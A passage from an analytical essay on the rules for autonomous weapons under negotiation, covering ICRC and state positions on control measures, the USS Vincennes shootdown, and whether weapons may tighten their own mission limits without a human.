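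Supporters can reply that a fixed rule would be worse. If a person had to approve every shot, a crew facing six missiles that arrive within 30 seconds would have less than five seconds to decide on each, because the interceptors also need time to reach them. If the rule required only preset limits and an off switch, a drone could hunt at sea for a week without anyone checking whether the area had filled with fishing boats. A rule strict enough to prevent that would leave the ship undefended.

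That is a good argument against fixing the moment when a person must act, but not against all fixed rules. The ICRC's two additional rules would allow both weapons in this example, since incoming missiles and warships are military by nature and neither weapon has to target individual people. Many road laws combine the two approaches by requiring drivers to choose a speed that suits the conditions and also to obey a limit.

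The effect of letting control measures vary with context depends on whether the measures are obligatory. Canada did not consider them existing or cumulative obligations, and Israel called them practical tools that may help in particular circumstances. On that view, a state that sends out a drone with no limit on area or duration, and no way to deactivate it, breaks no rule unless it also breaks existing law. The ICRC considers every measure necessary, though the details depend on the case. On its view, the text doesn't specify how large an area may be, but someone must still set a limit, so the drone would not comply in any context.

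The ICRC's version therefore imposes a requirement, but an undemanding one. A state could limit the area to a million square kilometres, though other governments could question that figure if the state disclosed it. Courts can decide whether a driver went too fast for an icy road, but states seldom let outsiders examine how they planned an attack. Even a well-drafted standard will have little effect unless somebody can check the limits that armed forces choose.

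### Machines that hold fire

Smith argued that a rule favouring human authority over weapons could impede machines that restrain people's use of force. Most participants in these negotiations assume that more human authority makes weapons safer.

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed that a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's computer system had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft. The captain had authority to fire, and a person launched the missiles. Of Article 36's three conditions, the attack most clearly failed the one on information. A machine that blocked fire at a climbing aircraft on a civilian air route might have saved the passengers, but it would have reduced the captain's control over the weapon.

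The draft of December 2025 would not have stopped a navy from installing such a block, because the draft covered only systems that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. It also encouraged some automatic restraint by allowing a weapon to deactivate itself if people couldn't deactivate it in time.

Its limit on changes to mission parameters is more awkward. If the patrol drone detects an unexpected group of refugee boats and shrinks its search area to avoid them, it has arguably made a significant change without human intervention, even though the change makes the patrol safer. Israel proposed ruling out only changes that would violate humanitarian law, but that would let the drone enlarge its area as well as shrink it. A better rule would let a weapon tighten its own limits but require a person to loosen them. On a ship under attack, though, holding fire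 can also lead to deaths, so the crew would still need a way to overrule the weapon.
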